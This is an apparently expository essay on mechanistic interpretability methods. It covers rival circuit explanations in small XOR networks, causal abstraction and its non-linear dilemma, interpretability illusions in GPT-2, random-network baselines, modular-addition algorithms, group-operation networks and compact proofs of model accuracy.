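Keeping $u_1$ and $u_2$ and setting the other two hidden units to 0 gives the right output in every row. These two units form a counting circuit, which checks whether the inputs add up to at least 1 but not 2. Keeping only $u_3$ and $u_4$ also gives the right output in every row. They form a comparison circuit, which checks whether the inputs differ. The two circuits are the same size and share no units. Removing either circuit leaves every output unchanged, so each seems both sufficient and unnecessary. Of the 16 possible sets of hidden units, six reproduce XOR, and no unit belongs to all six.

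Interventions on single units can help rule out competing explanations. If both inputs are 0 and the researcher sets $u_3$ to 1, the network outputs 1, whereas the counting circuit implies 0. Setting $u_1$ to 1 refutes the comparison circuit in the same way. After such a test on every unit, only the explanation with all four units remains.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two sources of the problem. The first is underspecification, where the data are insufficient to decide between explanations. This can be remedied by allowing fewer kinds of explanation. The second is overdetermination, where the network contains several routes that are each sufficient, as in the XOR example. This can be remedied by intervening in more ways. The paper proves that overdetermination occurs in an even smaller network, in which two units each copy a single input and the output is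 1 if either unit is 1. Either unit alone is a perfect circuit of the smallest possible size. Swapping the units leaves the network unchanged, so a preference for simplicity that treats them alike can't choose between them.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined how many rival explanations a trained network can have. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR from slightly noisy inputs. It was small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

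They first ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 circuits gave the right answer on all the test data. They then looked for ways to label each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, so that the labels matched the unit's activations from layer to layer. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent labellings each, or about 45,500 in total.

They also worked in the other direction. They started from a formula for XOR and searched for groups of units that behave like its intermediate steps under intervention. They tried only two formulas and found 159 perfect matches between a formula's steps and groups of units, with some for each formula.

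As the width of the hidden layers rose from two units to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one labelled circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. The circuit counts are lower bounds because the search skipped the largest circuits.

Not all of these explanations are serious rivals. Some circuits probably differ only by a redundant unit, as four of the six in the four-unit network do. Some labels may be accurate but partial descriptions of the same arithmetic. For example, a unit that adds two binary inputs has an activation of 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if we count anything above 0 as "on", and an AND gate if we count only 2.

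The result's implications for language models are less clear. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell as gates were added, up to about four. A language model does many tasks with the same weights, so it may have less room for redundancy than a network that only computes XOR. But the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones still contained 3,209 valid circuits. Sheng and Fu also cite 2026 work by Chen and colleagues, who penalised overlap between circuits and argue that a single task in a language model can have several faithful circuits with different structures. Large models therefore also seem to have competing explanations, although nobody can count them.

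### Matching interventions to an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a stricter way to connect an explanation to a network because it tests the intermediate steps as well as the output. A typical test has four stages.

1. Write down a simple algorithm with its own variables. For the indirect-object task, one variable could record whether the person giving the object is the one mentioned first or second. The algorithm then answers with the other name.
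2. Choose an alignment map, which says where the network stores that variable. The map is a reversible function that rewrites an activation in new coordinates, some of which the researcher assigns to the variable.
3. Run the network on a base prompt and a source prompt. Replace the variable's coordinates on the base prompt with those from the source prompt, convert back to an ordinary activation, and let the network finish. This is an interchange intervention. Make the same swap in the algorithm.
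4. Check whether the network and the algorithm now give the same answer, and repeat with many pairs of prompts. The share of matches is the interchange-intervention accuracy.

Suppose the base prompt is "Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", and the right answer is "Juana". In the source prompt, the giver is the person mentioned first. After the swap, the algorithm treats Juana as the giver and answers "Kristi". The network should answer "Kristi" too, even though its prompt still says Kristi gave the mango away.

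In symbols, let $z$ be the network's coordinates for the variable, $v$ the variable in the algorithm, and $x_n$ and $x'_n$ the $n$-th base and source prompts. For a network $f$ and an algorithm $A$, the accuracy over $N$ pairs is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\Big[f\big(x_n;\,z\leftarrow z(x'_n)\big)=A\big(x_n;\,v\leftarrow v(x'_n)\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't.

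Distributed alignment search, the method that Tigges and colleagues used for sentiment, trains the alignment map to maximize this accuracy. Researchers usually allow only linear maps, although the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction, the test can't fail. Under five assumptions, there is a perfect alignment between any network and any algorithm for the same task. The assumptions are:

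- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are
- different inputs give different activations at every layer
- at every layer, some activation leads to each possible output
- the network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables
- the network solves the task

A sufficiently complicated map can work like a lookup table. Because every input has its own activation, the map can determine the input from the activation and compute the value that the algorithm's variable should have. After the swap, it can output an activation that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. The map then implements the algorithm, and the network only has to pass along the result.

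The proof guarantees that such a map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues trained reversible neural networks as maps. On the indirect-object task, they reached perfect accuracy with randomly initialized Pythia models of every size they tried, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. These models couldn't do the task, so the result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can.

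Flexible maps also removed an apparent difference between layers. On a task that asks whether two comparisons have the same result, a small network's intermediate results had seemed harder to find in its third layer with linear maps. With flexible maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. But one algorithm, which kept a copy of the first input, stayed at around 50% accuracy with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think the maps weren't powerful enough.

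To make the test informative again, Sutter and colleagues recommend using linear maps when researchers have reason to think the network stores the variable linearly. Researchers without such a reason would have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no agreed way to do that. Linear maps gave more sensible results in the 410-million-parameter model, since their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task. But a linear map would miss a variable that the network stores in different places for prose and code. Even with linear maps, a high score for one algorithm doesn't rule out a high score for another.

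The best safeguard in their results may be to test the map on names that did not appear in its training prompts. The flexible map did badly on this test, apparently because it had learned about particular names and not about the order of names in general. A researcher who had tested only familiar names would have reported near-perfect accuracy.

### A patch that works by an unused route

Linear maps can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a network that copies a number $x$ to its output. It has three hidden units with activations $(x,0,x)$, and its output is twice the second activation plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output. The second could affect it but is dormant because its activation is always 0, so the output comes entirely from the third.

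Suppose the input is 1, so the hidden activations are $(1,0,1)$. A researcher patches in the value from an input of 5, but only along the direction halfway between the first two units. The first unit's activation differs by 4 between the two inputs, and the patch adds half of that difference to each of the two units, which gives $(3,2,1)$. The output is then $2\times2+1=5$, the same as for an input of 5. The patch succeeds although neither unit carries the signal, and patching either one alone would have left the output at 1.

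This can easily happen in a transformer's MLP. In GPT-2 small, an MLP has 3,072 hidden activations but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to look for the order of the two names in the eighth layer's MLP. The original study of the indirect-object circuit had found that this MLP contributes very little. They measured how much each patch reduced the difference between the scores of the right and wrong names.

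| What they patched | Reduction in the score difference |
|---|---|
| The whole MLP | −8% |
| The direction found in the MLP | 46.7% |
| The same direction without its ineffective part | 13.5% |
| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its ineffective part | 127.5% |

(A reduction of more than 100% means that the model now prefers the wrong name on average.)

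Patching one direction in the MLP had a large effect, even though patching the whole MLP slightly favored the right name. Most of that effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that doesn't influence later layers. If the network had been using the direction, removing that part should have made little difference, as it did in the residual stream.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that even intuitive, desirable explanations can count as illusions by this definition. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions.

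The objection is fair for the three-unit network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that one can rotate its hidden coordinates so that the "illusory" direction takes the role of the third unit. Nothing about the network's behaviour makes the original coordinates the right ones. In GPT-2, an equivalent rotation would have to mix the MLP with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the architecture. So it is reasonable to say that the MLP doesn't normally carry the order of the names, even if someone can use it to change the answer. Méloux and colleagues report another argument from the reply, that the direction still lets researchers predict and control the output. This is good support for a claim about control, but not for one about where the model keeps the information.

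### Comparing the result with a random network

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond. The scanner measures so many spots that some can seem to respond by chance, and the analysis had not corrected for this.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends an equivalent check for networks. A researcher runs the same method on copies of the network with random weights and counts how many of them score at least as well as the trained network. With $B$ random copies, of which $k$ do at least as well, the p-value is

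$$p=\frac{1+k}{B+1}$$

so 100 copies can give a value as low as about 0.01.

The authors compared probes on BERT, an older language model, with probes on copies of BERT that had random weights. Probes at every layer of BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. Random layers presumably still pass on a lot of information about which words a review contains, and a probe can learn that "horrible" signals a negative review. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only probes on BERT's middle layers did better than those on the random copies.

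A third experiment gave a clearer positive result. The researchers predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations as it read the place names. The model's initial word vectors accounted for about 45% of the variation. Random layers lowered this to about 38% by the last layer, whereas the trained layers raised it slightly, and the difference was far too large to be due to chance. Training had therefore taught the layers to do something with location, but a researcher who compared the probe only with guessing would have credited the layers with all of the probe's accuracy, including what came from the word vectors.

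The choice of random network determines what the comparison tests. The location experiment kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers, so it tested what the layers add. Randomising everything would have tested whether the model as a whole had learned anything about location. Other options are to randomise a single block, rotate the activations, shuffle the labels or use a checkpoint from early in training. Some of these take no more compute than one run of the model.

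This check also applies to the flexible alignment maps. If a map reaches perfect accuracy on a random network, perfect accuracy on a trained one is not evidence that training produced the algorithm. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also cites Heap and colleagues, who found apparently interpretable features when they trained sparse autoencoders on random transformers.

But comparing against a random network rules out only the possibility that the method would have found the same thing in any network. It doesn't show which of two explanations of the same trained network is correct. In the XOR example, most random networks would fail to compute XOR, so the counting circuit and the comparison circuit would both pass the check easily.

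### What to do when several explanations remain

One response is to keep testing until only one explanation is left. Anyone who believes, like Ayonrinde and Jaburi, that a network has a unique ur-explanation needs evidence that can single it out. More interventions help because an additional test can shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly but can't enlarge it. Méloux and colleagues also suggest requiring a causal reason for whatever an explanation leaves out.

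Requiring a completely unique explanation is probably too strict. No experiment could favour one numbering of a layer's attention heads over another. Méloux and colleagues give an example from physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe different basic quantities but make the same predictions. In a large network, redundant routes may be active only in some contexts, so nobody knows beforehand which interventions would reveal them.

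Researchers can also report the whole class of explanations that fit and claim only what those explanations have in common. Joshi and colleagues compare this to having two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Someone who can only look at the filings and weigh them should not claim to know which is magnetised until they can test them with a magnet. This is the most honest response, but it can leave researchers with very little to claim. In the four-unit network, the six circuits that reproduce XOR have no unit in common, so together they establish only that the network computes XOR, which the researcher already knew.

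The remaining option is to choose the simplest or most useful explanation. Simplicity is a weak guide here because the counting and comparison circuits have two units each. Even when sizes differ, Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node justifies rejecting a completely different explanation. Usefulness depends on what someone wants to do. Either circuit is enough to predict XOR, but stopping the network from computing it requires knowing about both, because the network still computes XOR when only one is disabled. Williams and colleagues would judge ways of dividing a network by how well they support prediction and intervention, which suits this case. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that a test of usefulness also needs a comparison with a random network.

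When several explanations still fit the evidence, the best default seems to be to claim only what they share. Researchers can then look for more evidence only when the explanations disagree about something the claim depends on. For example, if two explanations place the same variable in different layers, someone who wants to predict outputs may be able to accept both, but someone who wants to edit one of those layers would need to know which is right.

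### Whether agreement between methods helps

William Wimsatt, a philosopher of biology, argued in 1981 that we should trust a result more when several independent methods detect it, and he called such results robust. If three methods each have a one-in-ten chance of wrongly confirming an explanation, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is one in a thousand. If they always fail together for the same reason, the chance is still one in ten. Wimsatt therefore warned about methods that only seem independent.

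Many interpretability methods share assumptions. Linear probes, differences between average activations, distributed alignment search and sparse autoencoders all look for directions in activation space. Attribution patching estimates the results of activation patching, so agreement between the two mostly shows that the estimate was good. Both can miss a component if another can take over its function. The five methods that Tigges and colleagues compared all looked for a single sentiment direction in the same kind of template prompt, so their agreement couldn't have revealed whether the model uses more than one direction to represent sentiment or handles other reviews differently.

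Combining tests is most useful when they have different weaknesses. Reading a head's weights doesn't depend on the choice of prompts, but it can miss what later layers do with the output. Patching includes the later layers but can activate a dormant route. Running the model on new inputs requires no assumptions about its internals, but it can't locate a mechanism. If an explanation of the copying head passes all three tests, the agreement is less likely to come from one method's error.

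The GPT-2 experiment shows what such a combination can do. The search for a direction suggested that the MLP carries the order of the names, but patching the whole MLP contradicted this, and an analysis of the MLP's output weights explained why. In the residual stream, by contrast, two methods with different targets both found a direction that works. Besides the trained direction, Makelov and colleagues computed one from the slopes of the name movers' attention scores, without training it on the model's answers, and it reduced the score difference by 111.5%. However, both methods used the same model and the same kind of prompt.

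A researcher could measure how independent a set of methods is by running them on random networks, or on networks built to contain a known mechanism, and counting how often they err on the same network. But even if fully independent methods all detect the counting circuit, their agreement is good evidence only that this circuit exists, not that the comparison circuit doesn't.

### Rivals that agree locally and diverge elsewhere

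Suppose someone wants to extend an explanation of the four-unit network from inputs of 0 and 1 to all the digits from 0 to 9, without changing the network's units. According to the counting circuit, the output is 1 if the inputs add up to exactly 1, while according to the comparison circuit, it is 1 if the inputs differ. The two explanations agreed on every original input. There are now 100 possible pairs, and the network outputs 1 for the 90 pairs of different digits, so the comparison circuit is right about every pair and the counting circuit is wrong about 88 of them.

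The outputs on the original four inputs did not indicate this, and neither did the circuits' size or their success when run alone. Interventions showed that both circuits can affect the output, but not which one would give the right answers for larger digits by itself.

Most rival explanations don't need this much attention. A rival doesn't undermine the claim if it makes the same predictions on every input in the wider domain and under every intervention the claim covers. A rival whose predictions differ only under intervention matters if someone plans to edit the network. To extend a claim about outputs to new inputs, a researcher has to rule out the rivals that fit the old inputs but predict different outputs on the new ones.

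That also means the new inputs to try are those for which the explanations predict different outputs. Both circuits predict 0 for the pair (2, 2), so testing it can't distinguish them. For (2, 0), the counting circuit predicts 0 and the comparison circuit predicts 1, so one run is enough to choose between them. New names served the same purpose for the flexible alignment maps, because a map that had learned the order of names and a map that had memorised particular names would agree on familiar prompts and differ on unfamiliar ones. A thousand more prompts with familiar names would have been much less informative than a few with new ones.

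The hardest alternative explanations to rule out are those nobody has thought of. Méloux and colleagues could list every alternative only because their networks were tiny. In a larger network, a researcher can search for alternatives by fitting a second explanation to the same local evidence while favoring disagreement with the first on untested inputs. If the search finds one, the researcher can then run the network on the inputs where the two explanations disagree most. If it finds none, the original explanation is better supported, but only against the kinds of explanation the search could have produced.

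## Explaining a whole network

An explanation of a whole network would let a researcher work out what the network does on any input in its range of use, including inputs that nobody has tried. To do that, it has to cover every input in the domain. It also needs a rule for combining the parts, because a correct list of parts doesn't determine an output, and a limit on whatever it leaves out. For a network $f$, parts $g_1,\dots,g_n$ and a rule $C$ that combines them,

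$$f(x)=C\big(g_1(x),\dots,g_n(x)\big)+r(x),\qquad |r(x)|\le\delta\ \text{ for every } x\in D$$

where $r$ is the remainder that the account doesn't explain.

The absolute-value network has such an account. Its parts are the two units, the rule is addition, and the remainder is zero for every input. Someone who understood both units but didn't know the rule couldn't tell whether an input of −3 gives 3 or −3. Joining local explanations where they overlap is one way to get coverage. Kästner and Crook, who call for "holistic" explanations, are largely asking for $C$. The full set of weights also satisfies the formula, so a global account must also be much simpler than the network.

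### Systems that nearly come apart

Whether a simple account exists depends on how strongly the parts affect one another. In 1962, Herbert Simon described many complex systems as nearly decomposable, meaning that interactions are strong within each part and weak but not zero between parts. His example was a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Temperatures even out quickly within a room and slowly between rooms, so we can ignore the other rooms when predicting a cubicle's temperature over the next few minutes, and we need only the average temperature of each room to predict it over a day.

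In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), William Bechtel and Robert Richardson argue that decomposition and localisation assume near-decomposability. A scientist who assigns each sub-task to its own part assumes that the parts interact little, which may be wrong. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) places this kind of work at the lowest of David Marr's three levels, the physical implementation, below the algorithm and the problem that the system solves. The paper argues that a full understanding needs all three, and mentions the worm *C. elegans*, whose complete wiring diagram was not enough to explain its behaviour.

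Extending a local explanation to a whole neural network is risky. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, report that single neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things, and that some representations may extend over several layers. An explanation that assigns each neuron one function will be wrong about neurons that respond to several things. Redundancy, where several parts perform the same function, is also a problem. In the four-unit XOR network, removing either pair of units leaves the behaviour unchanged, so a researcher looking for the part whose removal destroys the behaviour won't find one.

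Even weak interactions can matter if there are enough of them. Suppose a network has 100 parts, and the interaction between any two changes the output by 0.01, up or down. A researcher who studies two parts at a time can safely ignore their interaction. But there are 4,950 pairs, so ignoring all the interactions could produce an error as large as 49.5. If the signs are random and independent, most of the interactions cancel and the error is typically about 0.7. A guarantee must allow for an error of 49.5 unless the researcher can show that this cancellation happens.

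### Adding numbers on a circle

The most famous attempt at a complete account concerns modular addition, in which we keep only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, as with the hours on a clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. There are 12,769 possible pairs, and the network trained on 30% of them. Its dimensions imply about 226,000 weights. According to Nanda and colleagues, it works like this:

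1. It places each number on a circle, storing the number $a$ as the cosine and sine of the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k=2\pi k/113$ and $k$ is a frequency.
2. It adds the angles of the two inputs. If these are $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the cosine of their sum is $\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta$, and a similar identity gives the sine.
3. For each candidate answer $c$, it computes $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is largest when $c$ is right.
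4. It adds up the results for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and picks the candidate with the highest total.

For example, 70 + 60 is 130, which leaves 17 modulo 113. At frequency 14, each step of one moves 44.6 degrees around the circle, so 70 is at 242.1 degrees and 60 is at 156.1. These add up to 398.2 degrees, or 38.2 after a full turn, which is also the angle for 17. The network has coordinates rather than angles, so it finds the cosine of 38.2 degrees by multiplying them: $(-0.468)(-0.914)-(-0.884)(0.405)=0.786$. If all five frequencies count equally, three of the candidates score as follows.

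| Candidate | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

The numbers 17 and 25 are hard to tell apart using frequency 14 alone, because the eight steps of 44.6 degrees between them add up to almost a full turn. The other frequencies separate them easily.

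A weighted sum of these cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues used the sum in place of the scores, the loss on unseen pairs fell from $2.4\times10^{-7}$ to $4.7\times10^{-8}$, so the sum did the task slightly better than the network. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, and removing all other frequencies improved it a little.

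This is close to a global account because the domain is small enough to check completely and the parts combine by addition. The 95% is an average, though, so the remainder could be larger for a particular pair.

### Another way to do the same sums

A complete account of one network may not apply to a similar network that learned the same task. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks on addition with remainders after division by 59. They call the algorithm above the Clock. In a transformer whose attention weights are constant, they found evidence of a different one, the Pizza, which averages the positions of the two inputs instead of adding their angles. The average lies on a line through the circle's centre, and the direction of the line depends only on the sum. The two algorithms score a candidate $c$ as

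$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w_k(a+b-c))\qquad \text{Pizza: } |\cos(w_k(a-b)/2)|\,\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor makes the Pizza weaker when the inputs are far apart on the circle. On an ordinary clock face, the factor is 0.97 for 12 + 1 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3, although both sums give 1. For 10 + 4 it is zero, because the two numbers are opposite each other and their average is the centre of the circle, where the lines for all the answers meet. A network can get around this by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one needn't be opposite on another. The constant-attention network got 32.8% of its sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

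For single circles in that network, the Pizza formula explained over 99% of the variation in the scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. Which algorithm a network learned depended on its width and on how much of the ordinary attention mechanism Zhong and colleagues left in place. Many networks used neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers.

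*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) disputes that the Clock and the Pizza are really different algorithms. It studies the inputs to the first layer's neurons, including those in two networks that Zhong and colleagues had released as examples of the two algorithms. In both networks, these inputs formed the filled disc expected from averaging points on a circle. The paper also proves that the Clock's representation can't occur at that stage under certain assumptions about the neurons, and reports that trained networks almost always satisfy these assumptions.

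*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both algorithms as forms of one more abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after several divisions. In the 70 + 60 example, frequency 14 narrows the answer to candidates about eight apart, such as 9, 17 and 25. Each of the other frequencies gives high scores to a different set of candidates, and only 17 scores highly at every frequency.

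The unified account convincingly explains how the networks narrow down the answer, but their outputs still seem to differ somewhat. Zhong and colleagues measured how much the correct answer's score depends on the distance between the inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher values mean less dependence. The network with ordinary attention scored 0.85, and the one with constant attention scored 0.17. So one account is enough to explain how both networks find the answer, but we may need two to predict their confidence in it.

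### Rival accounts of combining permutations

A similar dispute arose over networks that learn to multiply elements of a group. One such group, $S_5$, consists of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Multiplying two rearrangements means carrying out one after the other. For each of the 14,400 pairs, the network has to output the single rearrangement that has the same effect.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) claims that such networks represent each rearrangement as a matrix, use their ReLU units to multiply two matrices, and convert the product back into a rearrangement. It treats the trigonometric algorithm for modular addition as a special case. Stander and colleagues (2024) studied the same kind of network and proposed an explanation based on cosets, which are certain equal-sized groups of rearrangements. For example, one coset contains every rearrangement that moves the first object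 to the third place. In their explanation, a neuron's two inputs cancel when the product belongs to the neuron's coset. Otherwise, the neuron raises the scores of all rearrangements outside the coset.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both accounts describe individual neurons correctly, but neither explains how the neurons work together to select an answer. The matrix account doesn't show how ReLU units could multiply matrices, and the coset account doesn't determine how strongly a neuron responds when its inputs don't cancel.

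Their own account starts from a small set of points, $B$, that the rearrangements permute. For $S_5$, these can be five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions. Each ordered pair of points has its own neuron or neurons, and together they give the candidate $z$ the score

$$f(z\mid x,y)=-\sum_{b,b'\in B} b^{\top}\rho(x^{-1}zy^{-1})\,b'\;\mathrm{ReLU}\big[a^{\top}(b-b')\big]$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the inputs, $\rho$ turns a rearrangement into a matrix, and $a$ is a fixed vector. When $z$ is the right answer, $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$ leaves everything in place. The product $b^{\top}b'$ is then largest when $b=b'$, but in that case the ReLU is zero, so the terms that would have lowered the score most disappear.

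The formula is also useful because $x$, $y$ and $z$ affect the score only through $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$. A circuit that follows the formula exactly and gets one pair right must therefore get all 14,400 right. Few explanations of a network come so close to the economy that Kitcher wanted. We still need to know how closely real networks follow the formula.

### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose using an explanation of a network to write a program that computes a lower bound on the network's accuracy from its weights. The program must be sound, meaning that the bound never exceeds the true accuracy, even if the explanation is false. A record of the program's run and an argument that the program is sound together prove the bound.

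Brute force is one such program. It runs the network on every input and gives the exact accuracy, but it requires no understanding and takes as much work as possible. At the other extreme, proving that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no work. A good explanation should prove a high lower bound on the accuracy with much less work than brute force.

Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers that find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one attention head, which attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so for the sequence 40, 41, 40, 40 the head gives 53% of its attention to the 41, a narrow lead that is usually enough to produce the right answer.

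There are about 16.8 million sequences. One shortcut is to check only those with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Gross and colleagues prove that a network of this kind is right on a sequence if it is right on every such simpler sequence made from the same numbers, with the same largest and last number. Another shortcut groups together all numbers well below the largest, because they get little attention, and assumes the worst case for them.

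| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | $2^{47}$ |
| At most three different numbers | 95.31% | $2^{25}$ |
| Small numbers grouped as well | 70.2% | $2^{21}$ |
| The same, without the averaging step explained below | 34.9% | $2^{21}$ |

The first shortcut reduces the work by a factor of about four million and lowers the bound by less than five points. The next reduces the work by another factor of 16 but lowers the bound by 25 points.

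The last two rows show how understanding can improve a bound without extra computation. Suppose a score is $f(y)+g(y)$, where $y$ is 0 or 1, $f(0)=g(1)=10$ and $f(1)=g(0)=0$. The sum is always 10. A proof that takes the minimum of each part separately gives a lower bound of 0, because it combines values of $f$ and $g$ that never occur together. If we know that $g$ depends mainly on $y$, we can move that dependence into $f$ before taking the minimum, which raises the bound to 10. A similar step doubled the guaranteed accuracy of the networks.

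### Checking the rival accounts by proof

Wu and colleagues used the same approach on 100 networks trained on $S_5$. Their program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and computes how far the right answer's score is ahead of the others. It then computes the most by which that lead could shrink in the real network. If the lead on a pair is 5 and could shrink by at most 3, the real network must be right on that pair. If the lead could shrink by 6, the program counts the pair as wrong. One run is enough to check the idealised network on every pair because the formula is symmetric.

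Their explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks, and the program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. The average guarantee was only 50.4%, because about half of the networks had a guarantee near zero. Wu and colleagues found that many of those networks didn't follow the explanation. In some, the vector $a$ varied between neurons, and in others some pairs of points had no neuron. Among the 55 networks without either defect, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

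The coset account gave a bound of 0% for every network. This suggests that the account leaves out too much to determine a network's answers. It doesn't refute the account, because Wu and colleagues had to choose how to turn it into a program, and they say some of their worst-case assumptions may have been too severe. Interventions hadn't revealed this problem. When Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset account can't be right, the results still pointed in the direction the account predicts.

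A successful proof supports a stronger claim than an average score does. Wu and colleagues' program identifies the pairs on which the network must be right, so it establishes a claim about every input in that set. The proof doesn't show that the explanation is the only correct one, because a different explanation might lead to an equally good proof.

### Why the proofs are hard to scale

The main obstacle is that small errors can grow from one step of a proof to the next. Gross and colleagues approximated the product of four matrices by its most important direction, with little error. When they instead approximated each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy guarantee useless. They call such errors structureless noise and suspect that there may often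 be no short explanation of why they don't build up in practice.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to remove another obstacle, which is that someone has to write a new proof by hand for each network and task. It uses crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders that reconstruct many layers from one set of features, and shows how to turn any crosscoder into a proof. The error bound $\varepsilon$ at layer $l$ depends on the bound at the layer before:

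$$\varepsilon^{l}\le K\,\varepsilon^{l-1}+\text{new error at layer } l$$

where $K$ is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. If $K=2$ and each layer adds an error of 0.01, the bound after 12 layers is $0.01\times(2^{12}-1)$, or about 41.

Part of the new error comes from features that act on the same neuron, so measuring the error also tests near-decomposability. In a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories, the strongest feature at a neuron supplied only about 30% of the total strength of the features acting on it. A crosscoder trained to avoid such overlaps raised this share to 60% with almost no increase in the error of reconstructing the activations, and to 80% with about 20% more error. The model was the same in each case, so how nearly decomposable a network is depends partly on how researchers divide it into features.

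*Interactions between crosscoder features* reports informative bounds only within single MLP layers, and none for a full model. Bounding a language model's accuracy is also difficult because it requires defining the right answer for every input. This is easy when the task is to find the largest of four numbers, but not when a user asks for advice.

### Whether to aim for a complete account

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, argued in 2025 that the field should still aim for a full understanding of how networks work. Toward that goal, his team has tried training transformers with most of their weights forced to zero, so that their circuits are small enough to follow. Sharkey and colleagues also list building models that are easier to decompose among the field's open problems. An account of a network designed to be simple may not apply to the networks people use, but it could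 still show what a complete account of a language task looks like, which nobody currently knows.

Neel Nanda, who led the modular-addition study, now favours a more pragmatic approach that judges methods by their success on proxy tasks. Some evidence supports caution about more ambitious methods. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind deprioritised sparse autoencoders after disappointing results, including worse performance than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

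Sharkey and colleagues' definition of understanding covers both programmes. It requires the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms either to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. The pragmatic programme can succeed at the second without progress on the first, so its successes aren't evidence for a claim about the whole network. Its supporters can reply that a useful tool today is better than a complete account that may never arrive, and the results from compact proofs so far don't contradict them.

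### The objection from compression

Hendrycks and Hiscott think a complete account of a network is probably impossible. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, and they doubt that anyone could condense its behaviour into an explanation of about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If someone could, they argue, the model itself could probably be far smaller. They add that compression loses rare cases, which often carry the risks.

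A counting argument partly supports Hendrycks and Hiscott. A kilobyte contains about 8,000 bits, so there are about $2^{8000}$ possible one-kilobyte explanations, while a terabyte of weights allows about $2^{8\times10^{12}}$ settings. Almost none of those settings can have an exact explanation that short. But training doesn't choose settings at random, so a trained network could be an exception. The modular-addition network has about 226,000 weights and a description that fits in a few lines. That description could replace the network, as Hendrycks and Hiscott would predict, but it succeeded because the task was simple, which language probably isn't.

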